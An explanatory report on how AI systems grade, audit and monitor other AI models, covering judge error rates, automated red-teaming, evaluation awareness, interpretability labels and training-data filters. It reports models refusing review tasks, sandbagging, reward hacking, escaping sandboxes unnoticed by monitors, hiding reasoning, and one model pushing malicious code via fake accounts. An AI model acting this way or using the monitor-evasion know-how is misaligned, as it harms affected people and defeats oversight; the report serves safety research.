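Two of the models Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Different wording might have avoided the refusals, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's prompt to keep the results comparable. Weng and colleagues also lost verdicts, discarding 55 of the 300 items they gave to Gemini 3 Flash because their software could not read its replies. Any system that treats unflagged items as clean has to count refusals and unreadable replies separately, or it will pass items that no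 grader has judged.

### Choosing between research proposals

Companies also want models to help decide which safety research to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Models had to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced safety researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

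To produce the labels, four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used the revised scores and kept only those the researchers felt strongly about. It reached 77% when they also required the proposals in a pair to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale.

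The human figure is an estimate. Often no single researcher in the comparison group had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The models' scores are also uncertain. With 92 pairs, Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. It did better, at 69%, on a set of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how well each one fit it.

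Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so the test cannot establish which of them judges research best. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with people.

### Why the figures differ

The tests differ in what they asked, which items they included and where the correct answers came from.

| Question for the grader | Items in the test | Source of the correct answers | Best or average result |
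|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model comply with a jailbreak? | Half harmful, all flagged by another judge | Researchers and hired labelers | Under 60% correct on average |
| Is this answer to a spoken request unsafe? | 37% unsafe | Human annotators | 90.8% correct |
| Did the agent cheat? | About 9% cheating | METR staff and contractors | 87% caught in 2025, nearly all in 2026 |
| Did the agent underperform on purpose? | About 60% sandbagging | Mostly instructions given to the agent | 78% caught in 2025, about 80% in 2026 |
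| Which proposal is better? | Pairs with a clear expert preference | Safety researchers, after discussion | 60% correct |

The task affects a grader's accuracy most when the evidence is missing from what the grader reads. A better grader model is more likely to notice a changed clock, because the change is visible in the code. It helps less with deliberate failure, which may leave no evidence for it to find.

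The choice of answers explains much of the difference between the two HarmBench results. No other judge had filtered RAND's answers, while the coin-flip study kept only answers that a judge had already flagged. The two studies also used different judges, so the filter may not account for the whole gap. The proportion of harmful answers also differs between the tests, and that alone changes overall accuracy and the share of flags that are correct.

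Unclear criteria also raise the error rate. A flat refusal is easier to grade than a refusal that goes on to discuss the subject, or an answer that gives part of what the user asked for along with several warnings. The coin-flip study counted partial compliance as harmful, so a judge trained on a narrower definition of harm would be marked wrong each time it graded such an answer as safe. Some apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

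The labels differ in quality. METR doesn't have to guess which agents intended to sandbag, because it told them to, but they may not behave like agents that sandbag unprompted. Its reward-hacking cases occurred naturally, but METR found them partly through suspicious scores and keyword searches, which would tend to pick up the more conspicuous ones. A judge could therefore seem more accurate on both sets than it would be in use.

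The proposal to delegate only after measuring a judge's error is harder to follow for some judgments than for others. People can usually tell whether a model complied with a request by reading its answer, so a company can label a sample of its own traffic and find out how often its grader is wrong. But experts comparing research proposals agreed only 53% of the time before they talked. Baig and colleagues could measure models' errors only on the pairs where researchers ended up with strong, clearly separated preferences, which are the pairs where a company least needs a model's opinion.

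## What a clean report from an automated red-teamer shows

The error rates above measure how well a grader judges transcripts that already exist. An automated red-teamer also produces the transcripts. If none of the situations it invents brings out a particular fault, even a perfect grader won't report that fault.

### How an automated audit works

Petri is an open-source tool for this kind of testing. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company released Petri 3.0 and gave the project to an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

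An audit needs three models: a target (the model under test), an auditor that tests it, and a judge.

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. For example, the target might receive private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing.
2. The auditor turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target uses.
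3. After each reply, the auditor decides what to try next. It can add pressure, introduce new information, or rewind the conversation and take another route.
4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it on a list of dimensions, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) tested each target with 181 seeds. Two auditors each ran every seed once, and three judges from different companies scored every transcript, which produced 1,086 scores per target. Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's errors, but all 1,086 scores still come from the same 181 ideas about what might go wrong.

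A related tool, Bloom, also generates the ideas for tests. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the current version starts from a description of a behavior, such as sycophancy, writes seeds and scoring dimensions, and runs them through Petri. Because the starting configuration shapes the whole test, Anthropic tells users to publish it with any Bloom score.

Anthropic's researchers checked Bloom's scoring by rating 40 transcripts by hand and comparing 11 judge models with their ratings. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ratings, where 1 means both put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second, at 0.75. That is good agreement from a small sample, but the comparison only tests how well the judge scores finished transcripts, not whether a different scenario would have gone worse.

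### From transcripts to a release document

The 4,100-session audit in the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used the same design. The auditor, which Anthropic calls the investigator model, could give the target real tools on isolated computers, copies of Anthropic's internal code, and the beginnings of real sessions in which earlier models had acted recklessly.

The judge scored nearly every transcript on every dimension, relevant or not. For instance, it checked a conversation about personal finance for sexual content and political propaganda. The averages therefore depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic warns that their absolute values are often hard to interpret.

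The card condenses these averages into short conclusions. Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behavior overall than Claude Opus 5, and less than Mythos 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. The summary for Opus 5 called it Anthropic's "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". The last five words limit the claim to test scores, but they are easy to leave out when repeating it.

Anthropic also uses the scores in its August *Risk Report*, which argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected in its models. The claim rests on four supports: the alignment assessment, which includes the audit; experience with earlier models; experiments with deliberately bad training; and an analysis of how the company trained these models.

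Despite the clean audit, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught those incidents.

### Three explanations for a clean result

When an audit finds no sign of some behavior, the model may not have that tendency. Alternatively, the auditor may never have created the conditions that bring it out, or the behavior may have occurred without the judge noticing. A simple product connects these explanations:

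chance that a session reveals the behavior = chance that it creates the conditions × chance that the model then misbehaves × chance that the judge notices

An evaluator who sees no cases of misbehavior knows only that the product of three rates is small: how often sessions create the right conditions, how often the model then misbehaves, and how often the judge notices. Suppose these rates are 1 in 1,000, 50%, and 80%. Each session then has a 0.04% chance of revealing the problem, and an audit of 4,100 sessions will miss it about 19% of the time. If no session creates the conditions, the audit will always miss it.

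An automated red-teamer can miss a behavior if it never creates the conditions that trigger it. In Anthropic's computer-use training, some tasks rewarded guessing login credentials by presenting a login screen without supplying a password. Anthropic built a test around such screens, and every production Claude model tried to get past them with credentials it had not been given, in every run. A tester that never showed the model a login screen without a password would have found no trace of this behavior.

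Anthropic had searched for exploitable tasks like these before training, but it had used older, weaker models that could not find some of the tricks the newer model found. It also had not rechecked old tasks after improving the process. Giving the weaker models much more computing time and better instructions has since helped them find more.

The card lists several conditions that its main audit covers poorly, including very long sessions, groups of agents working together, conversations in languages other than English, and tasks that the model cannot complete without breaking out of its sandbox. Readers can use this list to see where a low score is weak evidence. Mythos 5 reviewed the draft and noted that the draft omitted some gaps Anthropic had discussed internally, such as limited coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could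 characterize behaviors that rare, and that it considers this an inherent limit of behavioral testing.

An outside partner ran thousands of trials of Fable 5.1 and found one in which the model exploited a flaw in the sandbox to read files it should not have had access to. The partner then searched its older transcripts and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test, and nobody had noticed.

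Monitors miss more when they read less of a model's output. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on tests by UK AISI, describes a monitor that checked a model's actions without reading its reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64% of all runs. When it did try in the most weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

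### How often auditors find a planted flaw

Researchers can estimate how much an auditor misses by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the auditor finds it. Anthropic describes auditing agents as able to flag concerning behavior reliably in many settings. The results it published in July 2025 varied widely with the difficulty of the task:

| What the agent had to do | Result |
|---|---|
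| Hold many conversations and report anything odd | Found 7 of 10 planted quirks |
| Build a test for a quirk described in advance | Test told the altered model from the original 88% of the time |
| Discover a hidden objective, in one investigation | Succeeded 13% of the time |
| Discover the same objective by pooling many investigations | Succeeded 42% of the time |

The hidden objective was the hardest to find because the agent had no specific target to look for. Researchers had trained the model to get high scores from the flawed scoring systems used in AI training, and to hide this. The agent could talk to the model, search data and use tools for examining the network's internals. The first test included only ten quirks, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

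In an exercise earlier that year, four human teams had tried to find the same objective, and three identified it within three days. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model and failed. This is the closest available comparison between human and automated auditors, and the humans appear to have done better. However, four teams are a tiny sample, each team had days to work, and access to the training data may have mattered more than whether the auditors were human.

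Anthropic ran an easier version of the test on Bloom. It used ten models instructed to behave oddly, and in nine cases Bloom's scores separated the altered model from the ordinary one. In the tenth, which concerned self-promotion, a manual check found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. Bloom had a description of the behavior to look for in each case, so the result does not show how often it would find a problem that nobody had described.

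Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is even harder to detect. In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game that compared ten ways to detect it. One team trained models to underperform, and another tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training could restore the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

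Detection rates for planted flaws may overstate how often an automated red-teamer would find real ones. Researchers know that a planted flaw exists and often choose one they can describe in a sentence, but a real flaw might appear only in an unusual combination of circumstances.

### Why more sessions do not fill the gap

A company that wants more assurance can easily run more sessions, which helps if the conditions are rare, because the auditor will eventually reach them. But if the auditor's seeds and habits never lead to the right situation, more sessions will only add irrelevant transcripts. The 4,100 sessions were roughly two attempts at each of 2,100 scenarios, so repeating the audit would test those scenarios more thoroughly without adding new ones.

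The hidden-objective results suggest that repeated investigations tend to fail in similar ways. If each investigation independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time. Anthropic's system pooled many investigations but succeeded only 42% of the time. Part of the shortfall may be because the system also had to recognize which of the competing findings was correct.

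Attack tests make it easier to measure the effect of a better tester separately from the effect of more attempts, because success is unambiguous. Gray Swan, an AI security company, trains an attacker called Shade to hide malicious instructions in material that a coding agent will read. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. An earlier version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning turned on and an extra safeguard turned off. A newer version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios.

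Running the earlier attacker another 8,000 times would have measured its 2.68% success rate more precisely, but it would not have prepared the evaluator for the newer attacker's 90.93%. Anthropic considers the newer attacker more permissive than the threats it expects in practice, so 90.93% is not a forecast of how often real attacks would succeed. With the safeguard on, the newer attacker succeeded 18.21% of the time.

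The card also reports that no attacks on Fable 5.1 in a web browser succeeded with auto mode on, across 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Statistically, that puts the success rate of those attacks below about 0.3%. But the testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who could study Fable 5.1's responses and adapt might do better.

Adding a new kind of tester is more useful than running the old one more times. An evaluator can use an auditor from another company, write new seeds after each real incident, or invite outsiders who do not share the developer's assumptions. Anthropic has done the second, adding scenarios and measures for sandbox escapes after incidents that its earlier evaluations had not caught. This covers known failures well, but each addition comes after someone else has found the problem.

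### When the model suspects a test

An auditor can create the right conditions and still see good behavior because the model has recognized the test. Researchers call this ability **evaluation awareness**. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

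The 96% figure does not show that the model was certain of being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result. In the worst case, though, the model would behave well whenever it thought it might be in a test. If the same 96% applied to an audit of 4,100 sessions, only 164 would then show how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test. Finding no misbehavior in 4,100 informative sessions would put the misbehavior rate below about 0.07% at 95% confidence. With only 164, the upper limit would be about 1.8%, or 25 times higher.

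Anthropic's own measurement counts only audit transcripts in which the model seems to have acted on its recognition of the test. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of whether acting on that recognition made the behavior look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers know the audit scores may be distorted but cannot correct them.

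Suspicion does not always improve behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs during a July 2026 UK AISI hacking exercise with internet access. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (UK AISI, 2026).

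*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

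Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model appears to think nothing is real. A model that attacks people it believes to be simulated may also attack real people it mistakes for simulated ones, as happened here. A pass under the same conditions should not be treated as comparable evidence of alignment, since good behavior caused by suspicion of a test does not show what the model would do otherwise.

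Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. The test scores alone are consistent with both explanations.

### The developers' reply

Developers have responded mainly by making tests harder to recognize. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks each auditor message before the target sees it and sends back any that seem implausible for rewriting. Anthropic also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and removing phrases that hinted at a lack of oversight. On Claude models, the two changes together cut by a median of 47.3% how often targets mentioned a test. The new seeds alone cut it by 21.7%, and the classifier alone by 37.2%.

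Anthropic made its test more realistic by placing the opportunities for misbehavior later in the conversation and surrounding them with routine material, which made them less obvious. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had probably just missed the opportunity. A more realistic test can therefore produce a cleaner result because models don't notice the chance to misbehave.

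Anthropic measured models' awareness of being tested only when they put it into words. It expects the changes to reduce unspoken awareness too, but had no firm evidence of how much. The gap between spoken and unspoken awareness may widen. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. If a future model mentions tests less often, it may suspect them less often, or it may only write down its suspicions less often.

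Another approach is to use parts of the real product. Dish, an addition to Petri that Meridian Labs developed with UK AISI's red team, runs the target inside the software that customers use, with its real instructions and tools. The auditor then plays only the user, so it has less to make up.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tested how much giving an auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code makes its audits more realistic. They paired audit transcripts with transcripts from real use and measured how often the audit transcript was judged the more realistic of the two. A rate of 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. The added materials raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often models cheated on the tasks.

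That last result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the artificial setting had not suppressed much cheating. The evidence would be stronger if the more realistic audits had come close to 50%. At 32.8%, a careful model could often still tell the difference. Suspicion of being tested may also affect cheating on coding tasks less than it affects behavior a model has more reason to hide.

Developers can also try to make a model's awareness of being tested matter less. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to act, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Researchers can check this by suppressing the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. They can also monitor real use. Automated monitoring of Fable 5.1's internal traffic found it working around restrictions in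 fewer than 0.01% of responses, and found no sandbagging or long-term deception. Those sessions contain no artificial scenario for the model to recognize, but the monitoring relies on another model to detect misbehavior, and few of the sessions offer the high-stakes opportunities that an audit deliberately creates.

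## Machine-written labels for a model's internal features

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave well and never say so, but the recognition should still leave traces in the computation behind its answers. Researchers look for these traces in the long lists of numbers inside the network, and they increasingly use another language model to describe in words what those numbers represent.

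### From numbers to features

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which researchers call an **activation**. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, which is a pattern across the list. A **feature** is one of these directions.

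A **sparse autoencoder** is a small extra network that researchers train to find features. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of directions d from a large dictionary, each multiplied by a strength z:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

In the classic version, training minimizes the squared error of this sum plus a penalty on the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few directions describe any one token. Training doesn't reward readable directions, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents.

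That is too much work for people. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 directions for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. At five minutes per direction, one person would need about three years of full-time work to read them all, and the model has 26 layers.

### How a model labels a feature

OpenAI automated the job in 2023, and most later systems follow the same four steps:

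1. Software runs a large body of text through the network and saves passages that activate the feature, usually including the strongest examples.
2. A model reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
3. A model receives the description and other passages, and predicts where the feature will be active.
4. Software compares the predictions with the real activations and gives the label a score.

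OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons (individual units) in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 then used each label to predict the neuron's activation token by token, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Predicting every token is expensive. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI released a cheaper open-source system, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In two of its tests, a model answers yes-or-no questions. In "detection", the model reads the label and decides whether a passage activates the feature. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether they match the label. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used this system to label 540 features for about $50, including $45 for scoring. At that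 rate, labeling and scoring the 73,728 features without human readers would cost about $6,800.

### Three ways a label can mislead

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran harder tests on 300 of OpenAI's neuron labels. The labels came from the top 0.6% by OpenAI's scoring, and all had a score of at least 0.8. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing examples of what each label described. They also searched a large collection of text for other passages that activated the neuron, and checked the test sentences by hand.

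Many labels were too broad. When a sentence matched the label, the neuron was active only 64% of the time. A neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and one labeled "color-related words" responded to "violet" but not "magenta".

Other labels fitted only the strongest activations. The labels covered half of the test passages that activated the neurons. The neuron labeled "days of the week", for example, was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

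OpenAI's scoring could not catch such errors reliably because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages will all contain "2000". If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.05%

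So the label will almost always get a perfect score, even though half of what it describes is wrong. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the dependence on example passages by training a model to write the label from the feature's direction.

A label can also predict when a feature is active without explaining what it does. For example, a neuron may activate when a text mentions a year, even if the network doesn't use that neuron to work out the next year. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced a neuron's value with its value from a different prompt, and checked whether the answer changed to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons affected the answers as their labels implied.

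Some features pass this kind of test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labeled "Texas" was active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Huang and colleagues suggest that single neurons may be the wrong unit to label, so their causal result does not carry over directly to sparse autoencoders. But Anthropic's test took a lot of human effort for a single prompt, and nobody can repeat that for millions of features.

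### High scores for random networks

A good labeling score should at least show that the network learned something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights, which cannot produce sensible text. A Llama model labeled 100 features from each autoencoder and took the fuzzing test. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and were further apart for smaller models.

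The labels for the random networks may have been correct. Features in those networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and such features are easy to describe correctly in any network. The fuzzing score measures how well a label fits, so it is weak evidence of whether the feature belongs to a learned computation such as planning or deception.

Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values instead, and the label scores fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If the same is true of real networks, a feature that a model uses only on the rare occasions when it conceals something is among the most likely to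 be missing from the dictionary, and so to have no label.

The scoring tests also have problems. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and labels. The software that built the tests put an average of 3.6 marks on passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 on passages where it was active. A rule that counted marks and never read the label was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language models that did the scoring. That rule used the number of marks on the inactive passages, but a version without this information still scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with the models' 84.4%.

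Chen did not find that the models had been counting marks, and published rankings of features may still be right. The labels do contain information. On passages without these clues, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when given the correct label and 0.01 when given another feature's label. But a score of 84% is hard to interpret if a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher, so Chen recommends publishing the best such rule's score alongside.

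### Describing a whole activation in sentences

Newer tools don't use the dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a pair of models that Anthropic has used in its audits. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from those paragraphs. Training rewards the pair when the prediction is close to the original. To keep the text readable, both models are first trained on Claude's summaries of ordinary passages.

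These descriptions have led to findings that people could confirm. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. Researchers guessed that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and then found such examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the hidden-objective game from the previous section, automated auditors with this tool identified the objective 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Auditors with other tools identified it less than 3% of the time.

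The descriptions also contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about names and other entities and 24% of claims about details. Readers can check these claims against the text, but they have no such reference for claims about what the model was thinking. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes and for claims that recur across several tokens, and try to confirm them by other methods.

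Šekrst and Geld object to the training goal itself. An accurate round trip proves that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

Experiments on small models support this objection. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed specific claims in the descriptions to false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes clearly affected the reconstruction, though the test probably missed some. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained one verbalizer on ordinary summaries and another on deliberately false ones. The second scored almost as well on reconstruction, 0.68 against 0.70, though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. But only 7.6% of the first verbalizer's claims were plausible, so Anthropic's much more accurate tool may have less of this problem.

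Still, the descriptions draw on more than the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment with versions of a model trained to hint at different secret words. When the versions were given identical text, the same verbalizer described their activations differently, which it could not have done from the text alone. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that a small model was usually better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself.

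But Bazzani and Mossing found that more training can make the tool less useful. Reconstruction kept improving, while the descriptions became better at revealing a book's historical period at first and then became worse. Neither longer training nor a better design helped the descriptions show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which matters more for safety. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

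### Searching for deception

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has learned to deceive people. They search the feature labels for words such as "lying" and "concealment", then check whether the matching features are active when the model does something suspicious.

If a researcher searches the labels for "deception" and finds a feature, its label may be too broad. The feature may respond mostly to fraud in novels, for example. The researcher can check by reading more passages, or by suppressing the feature and watching what the model does. If the search finds nothing, the researcher has no feature to test. The model may have no such feature, the dictionary may have missed it, or its label may use other words. If the dictionary captures half of the model's deception features, and the labels mention deception for half of those, the search will miss three out of four.

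Anthropic did something similar for Opus 4.6, but relied more on people than on labels. Its staff manually inspected the features whose activity had risen or fallen most during the later stages of training, and saw no particularly concerning pattern. The method can reveal problems, since it had earlier shown a dramatic increase in the activity of features related to being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would still miss a feature whose activity changed too little to be selected for inspection.

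### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Anthropic also ran an experiment on Opus 4.6 that did not depend on feature labels. Its researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognized tests. They used pairs of prompts, such as one stating that the AI was "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and one stating that it was having a conversation. For each pair, they subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's to get a direction for the difference. People therefore chose what each direction was meant to represent and named it after the prompts.

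The researchers made four such directions and suppressed them one at a time during the model's safety tests. For comparison, they did the same with directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Suppressing the "testing versus conversation" direction made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more in the automated audit. Its misbehavior rate rose above the normal rate for Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from cooperating with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying the model. The other three directions, including two that Anthropic had named "evaluation awareness", had much smaller effects. So a human-written name, like a machine-written label, is a poor guide to what a direction does until someone tests it.

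Misbehavior stayed near zero in other tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and scores on two sets of biology questions hardly changed. Anthropic saw no evidence of sandbagging in the biology scores, though these were not the dangerous-capability tests on which sandbagging would matter most. It also offered an innocent explanation for the increase in misuse, which is that the model may recognize bad intentions partly by asking whether a request is a test.

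Models helped measure the outcome. An automated auditor and judge produced the misbehavior scores. To check whether unspoken suspicion remained, Anthropic used an **activation oracle**, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle interpreted 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript, and Sonnet 4.5 graded its answers. Unspoken suspicion fell but stayed fairly common.

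That last result is the weakest. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that activation oracles tend to invent things and give vague answers. Anthropic also counted a transcript as suspicious if any of its 50 tokens suggested suspicion. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, nearly 40% of transcripts would count as suspicious even if none were.

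Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later applied the same 50-token rule to sentence descriptions. They checked their grader by hand and agreed with it on 97% of 186 descriptions. The method flagged fewer than 1% of real Claude.ai conversations as suspicious, so false alarms must be very rare in ordinary text. They may be more common in test transcripts, where a description of the task can easily sound like a remark about being tested.

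### How much the labels decide

In the public record, labels and descriptions are supporting evidence, and no company has said that they determine whether it releases a model. Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" these methods on Opus 4.6. The evidence it listed for its decision about the model's safety level included automated evaluations, trials with human participants, expert red-teaming and outside assessments, but not the study of the network's internals.

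Their role has grown since then. In November, Bazzani and Mossing described natural language autoencoders as "commonly used in pre-deployment model audits". Researchers used them on Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. For the September models, Claude also sifted through the descriptions before people reviewed its findings.

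Machine-written descriptions can determine what researchers examine. A researcher has no reason to open a feature labeled "punctuation", or a transcript whose descriptions mention only formatting. Researchers may also have descriptions for only some of the tokens in a long transcript, because Anthropic considers it impractical to describe every one. If signs of deception appear at 5 tokens out of 5,000, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 95% of the time. Anthropic tries to confirm findings from the descriptions by independent methods, but it can only do so for descriptions that someone has noticed.

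## Classifiers that filter training data and live requests

Feature labels influence what researchers look at, whereas a classifier filter is designed to decide which documents and requests get through. People still choose what it should block and how cautious it should be, but they can correct its mistakes only if someone notices them. Mistakes are harder to notice in training data than in live requests, because there is no user to complain when a document is blocked.

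### How a training-data filter works

A language model gains most of its factual knowledge in **pretraining**, when it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. If some of those documents explain how to make weapons, the model may learn that too. Developers can use a filter to remove them before pretraining. They can also train the model to refuse questions about making weapons, but attackers can often get around the refusals. Methods for erasing the knowledge after pretraining often fail or damage the model's other abilities.

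Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how Anthropic tested a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. Researchers built a classifier that scores each document for harmfulness.
2. They chose a threshold, and software removed every document that scored above it.
3. They trained one model from scratch on the filtered documents and another on the same number of unfiltered ones.
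4. They compared the two models on questions about dangerous and ordinary subjects.

The researchers had no labeled documents to test their classifiers on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. Sonnet, following written rules, was also the best classifier on these synthetic documents, and a much smaller model trained on labeled examples was close behind. Running Sonnet on the whole collection was too expensive, so the researchers tried it as a second step after the smaller model. This combination slightly raised the weapons knowledge of the model trained on the filtered data instead of reducing it. The researchers suspect that the classifier's good test score was misleading because the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

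The smaller classifier worked better alone. Accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

At the chosen threshold, scores on code, prose, math, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly.

### *Deep Ignorance*

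EleutherAI and UK AISI got a larger effect with a broader filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and tested them on biology related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself.

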